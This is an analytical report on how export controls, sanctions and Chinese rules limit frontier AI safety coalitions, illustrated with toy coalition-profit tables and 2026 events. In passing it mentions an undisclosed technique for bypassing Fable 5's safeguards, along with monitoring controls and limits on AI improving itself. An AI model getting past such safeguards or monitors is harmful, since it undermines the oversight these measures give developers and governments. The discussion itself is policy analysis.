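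Private organizations sometimes include nationality restrictions in their own terms. The Center for Internet Security's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Services and Consulting CIS Controls Membership* define a member's affiliates to exclude any company located in China or organized under Chinese law. INFORMS, a society for operations research, refuses participants on several US government lists, including one that restricts exports to the listed companies but doesn't ban them from meetings. Refusing everyone on a list takes less work than checking what each participant may lawfully receive.

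### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Emailing controlled technology to a partner in another country is an export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. Permanent US residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

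A coalition has to know the nationalities of the people who take part as well as those of its member companies. If the members of an AI coalition lent it engineers, as SEMATECH's did, the coalition might need licences for some employees of its American members.

The main exception to export rules is for published information, which includes most unclassified technology and software once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely. Research that scientists intend to publish is also mostly exempt, as is a draft that they send to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects such exceptions to the First Amendment, which protects free access to information.

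The exception for research intended for publication fits poorly with the compromise of giving members results six months before everyone else. The results are unpublished during those months, and the deliberate delay may mean that they no longer qualify. A coalition with foreign members would have to check whether each result needed a licence, or publish immediately and give up one of the rewards for joining.

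Much AI research is not on the list of specially controlled technologies, so an American developer can often share it with a Chinese company without a licence. But the Commerce Department also keeps an *Entity List* of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Americans need a licence to send a listed company anything that the export rules cover, however ordinary, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

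### Huawei and the standards bodies

The Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks, on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei was a leading participant in the bodies that write technical standards, where competing companies exchange unpublished information so that their products will work together. After the listing, American engineers had to consider whether speaking at these bodies' meetings was an illegal export.

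The department took five years to solve this problem. It first issued a temporary licence for work on 5G standards, then in June 2020 allowed Americans to share some low-level technology with Huawei in standards organizations. But that exception covered only Huawei and its affiliates, and other listed companies attended the same meetings. According to the department's account in the Federal Register (2024), American companies stopped sharing information even in legitimate standards work. Standards bodies began to regard the United States as a poor place to meet.

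A second rule, in September 2022, covered more listed companies but left out over 400 that the department had added since June 2020 under other provisions. One organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that excluded companies could write competing standards and keep quiet about security flaws they discovered.

In July 2024 the department removed standards work from the scope of the export rules if the technology is low-level or concerns encryption and the standard is public or intended to become public. It concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed companies see such technology. The department had reason to defend its controls, so its conclusion is good evidence that they had done damage, though the rule includes no count of the meetings or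 contributions lost.

AI developers could use the same exception to write a shared safety test with a listed Chinese company. The exception wouldn't cover a warning about an unpublished attack unless the warning was part of work on a standard.

### Listed developers and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Several Chinese AI companies are, like Huawei, on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, saying that the company's research helped to modernize China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Because the list names individual companies, an American developer may be free to send an unpublished safety method to one Chinese developer but need a licence to send it to another.

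On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls against an American developer, Anthropic. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

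Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach such services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order applied to users from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

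The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which had prompted the government's directive to suspend access to the model. According to Lawfare, the White House adviser David Sacks compared the technique to making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

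On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) listed them in an annex and extended the permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. For a few days, the government's list worked as an exclusive membership rule. DW reports that the department lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

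The order's legality is uncertain. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights or code, and the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote use of software is not an export. The department's best counterargument is that a competitor could extract the technology through distillation, by asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This argument is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

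The theory that using a model counts as receiving an export matters more to a research coalition than the weeks of lost access. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Under that theory, the department could block a similar exchange with a foreign developer by sending one letter. It could also interrupt work with friendly governments, such as the tests of Fable's safeguards that Britain's AI Security Institute joined before the release.

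Under a nominally voluntary framework, the government has since asked developers to show it their strongest models before release. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished in October and that it was unclear whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A coalition can't plan joint tests with foreign members until this is clear.

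### Sanctions and open source

Most published software is exempt from export controls, but not from sanctions. If the US Treasury blocks a company, Americans cannot do business with it or provide it services, even if everything they discuss is public.

In October 2024, a leading developer of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the file that lists the kernel's maintainers. The only explanation at first was "various compliance requirements." Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision. Another senior developer then explained that people could not be listed as maintainers if their employer was under US sanctions or belonged to a company that was. Although Linux is used worldwide, the project had to follow American law because much of its infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States.

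The removed maintainers lost their authority but could still use and change the software, as anyone can under its licence. Sanctions can therefore exclude a member from an open project so that the project loses that person's work, while the person can still use the results. The removals were also sudden and poorly explained, which worried contributors elsewhere who had broken no rule.

RISC-V International tried to reduce this risk by moving its incorporation from Delaware to Switzerland. It maintains RISC-V, a free specification of the basic instructions a processor can carry out, and its members have included Huawei, Alibaba and American chip companies. It announced the move in November 2019, six months after Huawei's listing, and completed it in 2020. Its chief executive said that no restriction had yet affected the organization but that members around the world would be more comfortable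 if it were not American.

RISC-V's move to Switzerland protects the organization more than it protects cooperation among its members. A Swiss association can admit a Chinese company without US government approval, but its American members must still follow American law about what they share. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the government to restrict American work on RISC-V with Chinese companies. Publishing the specification gives RISC-V stronger protection than the move does.

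### China's own limits

Chinese developers can also take part in a foreign coalition only if their own government tolerates it. In 2020 China began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including some for speech and personalized recommendations. The rules can apply to research that has already left the country. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with export controls.

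Data rules can stop a coalition from pooling the records it wants to study. A company needs a security assessment before exporting data that the authorities classify as important. Logs of how people misuse a model might fall into that category, and they also contain personal information.

Another rule, in China, restricts warnings about security flaws. Since September 2021, a company that discovers a security flaw in its own network product has had to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used on millions of servers, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company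 had not promptly told the ministry too. If regulators treat an AI model as a network product, a Chinese developer could tell Anthropic about a flaw in Claude but could not warn a coalition's other foreign members until the flaw was public.

Travel restrictions limit the informal contact that research partnerships depend on. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the restrictions may not apply to every company, but even a few such restrictions would make it hard to send researchers to a joint laboratory.

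### How a border changes the coalitions

Suppose that five of the eight firms in the earlier example are American and three are Chinese, and the law forbids them to share unpublished know-how across the border. As before, A = 50 and nothing leaks.

| Rule | Coalitions | Profit of each firm in the largest | Profit of each other firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members choose freely | 6 and 2 | 50.6 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
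| No sharing across the border | 5 and 3 | 45.9 | 22.8 | 11.8 |
| Every firm must be admitted | All 8 | 41.5 | – | 8.4 |

Under the ban, each country's firms form a single coalition. If the five American firms dropped one member, the remaining four would earn 44.4 each instead of 45.9, because they need its know-how to compete with the Chinese coalition. The ban replaces one split of the firms into coalitions with another, and buyers pay slightly more than they would if the firms chose their partners freely.

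The American firms still earn more when foreign firms are barred than they would if they had to admit everyone, so they would have a commercial reason to support a security rule if the alternative were open membership. The Chinese firms do much better in their own coalition than the excluded pair does when members choose freely, so a ban can also strengthen the foreign rivals it was meant to hold back.

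If only one firm is foreign, the ban helps the largest coalition. Six of the seven domestic firms would exclude the seventh and earn 53.8 each, more than the 50.6 they could earn without a ban. They would earn more because the ban stops the excluded domestic firm and the foreign firm from working together.

Limits on foreign members may matter less for research that everyone can read. In the public-good illustration, free-riding already kept eight firms to coalitions of three, three and two, which did 22 units of research. If five of the firms are American and three are Chinese, they can form the same coalitions within their own countries. The limits would reduce research if a stronger agreement could otherwise have held all eight firms together, because two coalitions, each containing all of one country's firms, would do 34 units instead of 64.

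Under these limits, publication is the main lawful way for results to cross the border. Huawei can belong to the Agentic AI Foundation while on the Entity List because the foundation's code is public. Publication is also hard for the U.S. government to restrict. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government with limited legal options for regulating open-weight models.

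Publication lets an excluded developer receive results without contributing anything unpublished in return. The developer may want to share its failed experiments or help adapt a method to its own model, but the law can prevent both. It then free-rides involuntarily, and the coalition cannot legally offer it most of the usual incentives to contribute, such as members-only computing time.

### Security and shared risk

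The security case for excluding foreign members is strongest where safety research contains dangerous information. A thorough test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon includes questions and answers that would help someone build one. Other thieves could learn what worked from a report on how attackers stole a model's weights. Regular meetings also give an intelligence service a chance to learn what each researcher works on and to recruit some of them. A company may be unable to keep such information from its own government, however sincere its researchers are, so a coalition that vets only the company would miss the risk.

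Supporters of exclusion can add that some safety methods also make models more capable. If such a method improves a military system, sharing it with a rival country creates a security risk that no commercial partner would take into account.

The argument against excluding foreign developers is that an accident abroad can still do harm at home. In the earlier example with eight developers, each developer that adopted a new safety method reduced every developer's expected loss by 2.5. If the law keeps the method from three of them, every developer's expected loss is 7.5 higher than if all eight used it. That adds up to 60 for the industry, before counting harm to the public. The ban is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much damage to security.

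Exclusion also reduces what a government can learn. The standards rule was a response to American companies hearing less about other countries' plans and security flaws after they stopped attending meetings. An excluded AI developer likewise has a reason not to report a new danger, and its own government may forbid it from doing so.

Whether a coalition should share a result with a foreign member depends more on the result than on the member's nationality. Methods for detecting deception in a model, or for testing whether its safeguards survive retraining, reveal little that would help an attacker, so developers can publish most of them. Model weights and weapons-related test questions are too dangerous to share even with many domestic companies. Urgent warnings are harder to share because they help most before they are public, when American and Chinese rules are most likely to block them.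 The two governments could each authorize a narrow channel for such warnings without agreeing on who may join the coalition's other work.

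## Would every frontier AI developer join

National-security law keeps some developers from joining the same safety research coalition, but most of the others could lawfully join one if its members agreed. Many already belong to several overlapping groups. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest to a research coalition, because its members share threat reports and have helped fund outside safety research. The other groups write standards or make public promises.

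| Agreement | Type | Developers that take part | Developers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Loose research coalition | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards body | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All others so far; membership rules undecided |
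| White House accord (September 2026) | Pledge | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Pledge | Contributors include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | The announcement does not name Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Pledge | 16 companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
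| Chinese industry's AI safety commitments (December 2024) | Pledge | 17 Chinese companies at first, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | American and European developers |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary way to comply with EU law | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta, Chinese developers |

Agreements that require the least of their members tend to attract the widest range of developers. In Seoul, companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. That pledge is the only agreement in the table with both American and Chinese developers. The six companies listed for the Forum, where members share unpublished information, are all American.

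Meta declined to sign the EU code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what European law required. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation. A developer that refuses the code is still bound by the law behind it, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

Sources differ on whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called in September 2026. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in describing Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks, names companies only as contributors in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils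 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Meta's absence from the announcement is therefore weak evidence that it disagrees with the principles.

Another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). By August it had more than 120 members and had proposed its own safety guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Far fewer than 120 companies train frontier models, so most of the alliance's members cannot be frontier developers.

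### The planned Standards Authority

In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three companies were working on one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted an organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release.

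The Authority would set standards for those tests and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. It might also test models itself. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group had not decided how to divide this testing between the Authority and the US Commerce Department's testing center.

The three companies modeled the Authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The Authority would have similar tasks but no power to make anyone join. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According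 to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it.

Without legal force, the Authority has to make its approval worth the cost of the tests. Insurers, large customers or government buyers could make it worthwhile by requiring that approval. A developer that had stayed outside would then need approval from a body run by its competitors.

The founders have not settled who may join. 李 reports that the founders do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-weight developers. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier, however, and could add these companies later. An exempt developer avoids the expense of testing for now, but its rivals write rules that may eventually apply to it. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, called the leading American developers a "cartel" and said the real dispute was over who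 writes the rules and who may take part.

This objection is much stronger against a standards body than against a coalition that publishes its research. A developer outside the coalition can still read the results. Reading a standard helps little if it makes the developer's own product hard to sell. Steel-conduit makers tried to use a standard this way against plastic conduit.

### The White House accord

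Six companies signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Trump published it as an accord on "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

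- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

A company can do all of this without its competitors, so the accord is mainly a pledge. The cooperative part is a promise to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices. Those meetings could affect membership because they bring xAI together with Forum members.

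Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to accounts in Semafor and Politico cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. He had opposed a government-backed regulator, so he may have preferred an undemanding voluntary agreement that made a stricter one seem less necessary. This motive is inferred, though, and the accord also gives Meta new duties. At first the accord had no penalties or timetable. By early December, LaCasse reports, the companies and a White House task force had agreed to deadlines of 31 December for the internal teams and outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for the controls and board committees. The consequences for a company that missed them were still unknown.

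### What each developer would gain

These agreements show what developers will promise in public, but they are only indirect evidence of whether developers would pool research. The claims here about what each developer would gain from a research coalition, and whether the members would want that developer to join, are inferences from what it sells and what it has already signed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably have the most to learn from one another. Their models are the most capable, so each may have seen dangers that smaller developers have not. They can read one another's papers for free, but not reports of failed safeguards or unpublished tests. They would probably also admit one another, because they have similar know-how and already work together. American law allows joint research, although the subscribers' lawsuit gives them a reason to keep it well separate from any agreement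 about the speed of AI development.

Even these three guard what they know about building models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have since published curves showing how their models improved over several years. They seem willing to share measurements of progress but not the methods behind it. Some safety questions, such as how soon AI could improve itself without human help, are hard to study without discussing those methods.

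Meta and xAI have more to learn, judging by their low grades in the *AI Safety Index*, though the grades may reflect priorities more than missing knowledge. If they do, membership would change little unless it came with duties. The leaders would probably still want both companies to join, because an accident at either would hurt them too, and antitrust law applies equally to all of them. The two companies' choices so far suggest that cost is the main obstacle. Meta already belongs to the Forum, and both signed the accord, but neither accepted the whole EU code. They would probably join a coalition that exchanged warnings but hesitate to join one with expensive obligations.

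Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Both belong to the Forum, signed the EU code and contributed to the Dumfries House Principles, so they do not seem generally reluctant to cooperate. They may have held back from signing because they see themselves mainly as hosts of other companies' models, though Nvidia signed despite being mainly a chipmaker.

A research coalition would have good reasons to admit Microsoft and Amazon. They host many developers' models, so they can see attacks that no single developer sees. They also own large amounts of computing power, which a coalition could offer only to its members. The benefit to the two companies is less certain, because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic may already give them some of the knowledge that members would share.

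Mistral, the French developer, received the lowest score in the index. It would gain most from practical help in applying methods that are already public. Its duties under the EU code overlap with those a coalition might impose, so joining could add relatively little to its obligations. The members might learn little from Mistral, but they would also have less to fear from it than from one another, and a European member would make the coalition look less exclusively American. American export rules allow most safety research with a French company, though the June order against Anthropic, which covered users from every country, showed that this can change suddenly.

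The four Chinese developers differ in what they have signed and in what American law lets members share with them. Z.ai made the Seoul commitments under its old name, but it is on the US Entity List, so American members would need a licence to send it unpublished work. Alibaba is a dues-paying member of the Agentic AI Foundation. DeepSeek has signed the Chinese industry's commitments, which also cover testing and safety research. Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model, so it may have the most useful experience to contribute.

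All four might value early warnings, and perhaps value even more the credibility that membership would give them with foreign customers. They already get published papers and test software for free. The leading American developers would probably refuse to admit them. Moonshot competes for many of the same customers, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Chinese rules would also stop the four developers from passing on some warnings about security flaws. Commercial rivalry, American law and Chinese law all work against membership, so easing any one of these obstacles would probably not be enough.

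### The case of open-weight developers

All four Chinese companies release open-weight models, as do Mistral and now Amazon, so membership terms could divide developers by business model as well as by country.

Open-weight developers can carry out duties that end at release, such as testing, at about the same cost as closed developers. But they cannot control downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. A coalition that required continuous monitoring would therefore, in effect, exclude open-weight developers.

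A rule against releasing the weights of models above a certain capability would cost open-weight developers even more. Suppose dues are 10, the members-only benefits are worth 15, and the rule would cost an open-weight developer 30 in lost business. A closed developer gains 5 by joining, while the open-weight developer loses 25. The coalition could exempt the open-weight developer from the rule, but closed members would then compete with a company that doesn't have to follow it. Raising the benefits above 40 would also bring the open-weight developer in, but that is difficult when the research itself is free to nonmembers.

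Joining may also benefit an open-weight developer less. A company that learns of a new attack can repair a hosted model the same day for every customer. An open-weight developer can fix its next version but cannot make anyone replace the old one. Shared threat reports, probably the most practical benefit a safety coalition could offer, therefore protect fewer of an open-weight developer's users.

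Open-weight developers have access to published methods whether or not they join the coalition, and those methods may be the only useful thing its members can give them. This weakens the case for prioritizing their membership, unless joining would make them more likely to apply the methods.

There are two arguments for including open-weight developers anyway. They know more than closed developers about what people do to a model after downloading it. And if the coalition later writes standards, their absence would make unworkable rules more likely. A separate class of membership could limit their duties to the period before release, including testing what the model can do after someone retrains it.

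A coalition could also ask for a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model only as a hosted service and publishes the weights if no serious problem appears. This would preserve the business model but make it less appealing, because a 90-day wait would roughly double the 93-day lag of the best open-weight model. If a model were so dangerous that its weights should never be released, staging would not help, and the developer would have to give up the release or leave the coalition.

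### An agreed limit on capability

Sharing research lets every member keep improving its products. An agreement to limit development is harder to sustain, and two of the leading developers are now discussing one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair if each developer judges its own safeguards, but less so if an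 independent body does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, so a lower figure means a better model. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

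Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and follow instructions, does not count toward the loss, so a developer could stop at the limit and still use it to make its model more capable.

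Even with a perfect measure, a limit would reward outsiders more than shared research does. In the eight-firm example with A = 50, each firm on its own earns 32.1. Suppose buyers would pay 3 more per unit for the next generation of models, which affects profits exactly as a cost cut of 3 would. Seven firms have made an agreement, and the eighth is deciding whether to join.

| What the seven agree to do | Eighth firm's profit outside | Eighth firm's profit inside |
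|---|---|---|
| Pool their know-how and keep it closed | 1.0 | 41.5 |
| Pool their know-how and publish it | 52.2 | 41.5 |
| Hold back the next generation | 69.4 | 32.1 |

When the seven publish, the eighth firm uses everything they know and keeps its own know-how secret. It gains only about 11 by staying out, because its rivals have improved as well. If the seven instead agree to a limit and hold back, the eighth gains about 37 by staying out, because it improves alone and takes their customers.

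A single outsider can also make it much harder for the members to keep to the limit. With one outsider, each of the seven members earns 28.4. If one of them also broke the limit, it would earn 64.0, and the six still keeping to it would earn 25.0 each.

Fear of an accident could outweigh this temptation. If an accident would cost the eighth firm 1,000, the firm would join if its own restraint lowered the chance of an accident by more than 3.7 percentage points. The required reduction is much smaller if the limit takes effect only when all eight firms sign. If the eighth firm refuses, all eight release the next generation and each earns 36.0, so signing costs the eighth firm only 3.9. It would sign if restraint by all eight lowered the chance of an accident by more than 0.4 percentage points.

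A clause of this kind is also more believable here than in a coalition for public research, whose members hurt themselves by dissolving the agreement. After another firm broke the limit, each of the seven would raise its profit from 28.4 to 36.0 by going back to full speed, and would hesitate only if the extra danger reduced its payoff by more than 7.6. But they first have to notice the breach, which is difficult when a developer can train a model in secret or improve it in ways that the agreed measure doesn't capture.

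This example treats the firms as equal, so it leaves out a problem with laggards. A limit just above the leaders' present level does not constrain a laggard until it catches up, so its early signature is weak evidence of what it will do later. If the American leaders had stopped on 3 December 2026 and Moonshot had kept up its pace, Moonshot would have caught up with their public models in about three months. It might have taken longer, because followers learn partly by studying the leaders' latest models. Either way, the leaders have a strong reason to insist that Chinese companies join a limit, even if they would refuse the same companies in a research coalition.

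Governments would also have to agree. OpenAI notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Within one country, a law could replace a private agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes principles for such a law in his second essay on pacing. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. An American law could bind Meta and xAI whether or not they wanted to join, but it would have little control over what Moonshot trains in China.

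### Three possible outcomes

The public-good illustration roughly compares the ways developers might organize safety research that everyone can read. As before, five of the eight firms are American and three are Chinese.

| Outcome | Total research | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each firm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coalition of all eight | 64 | 32 | – |
| An American coalition of five and a Chinese one of three | 34 | 21.5 (American), 29.5 (Chinese) | – |
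| An inner group of three, with five outside | 14 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A single coalition of all frontier developers would do by far the most research and leave every firm better off than in either of the other cases, but it is also the least likely to form. It needs permission from two governments and admission terms that open-weight developers can accept. Even then, each member could gain by leaving if the others carried on. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September 2026, but this does not permit the companies to share unpublished work. A coalition of everyone is more plausible for one narrow task, such as passing on urgent warnings, because each member would give up little and could lose a great deal by missing a warning.

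Separate national coalitions would avoid most of the legal barriers but duplicate some work. An American firm would gain by leaving its coalition of five, getting 25.5 instead of 21.5, while a Chinese firm would gain nothing by leaving its coalition of three. To hold together, the American coalition would therefore need outside pressure or a members-only benefit. The White House could supply such a benefit by giving members access to government tests or contracts. The accord and the Chinese industry's commitments are possible starting points, though neither yet pools research.

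The most likely outcome is an inner group of the three leaders with other developers around it, because this needs the fewest new agreements and already partly exists. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could take part through the Forum, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers could use whatever the group published. The figure of 14 probably overstates how much research this arrangement would lose, because it is calculated as if all eight firms were equally good at research. The three leaders do much of the published safety work. A greater weakness is that no member could make the outsiders apply that work.

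An inner group of developers can do useful research while others stay outside, but if it alone limits the capability of its models, the outsiders have time to overtake it. National coalitions could each adopt a limit only if each country could verify that the other was complying. Published perplexity figures would not be enough, since the developers produce them and they leave out later training. Inspectors would need access to the computers on which both countries train their models, including unannounced models.
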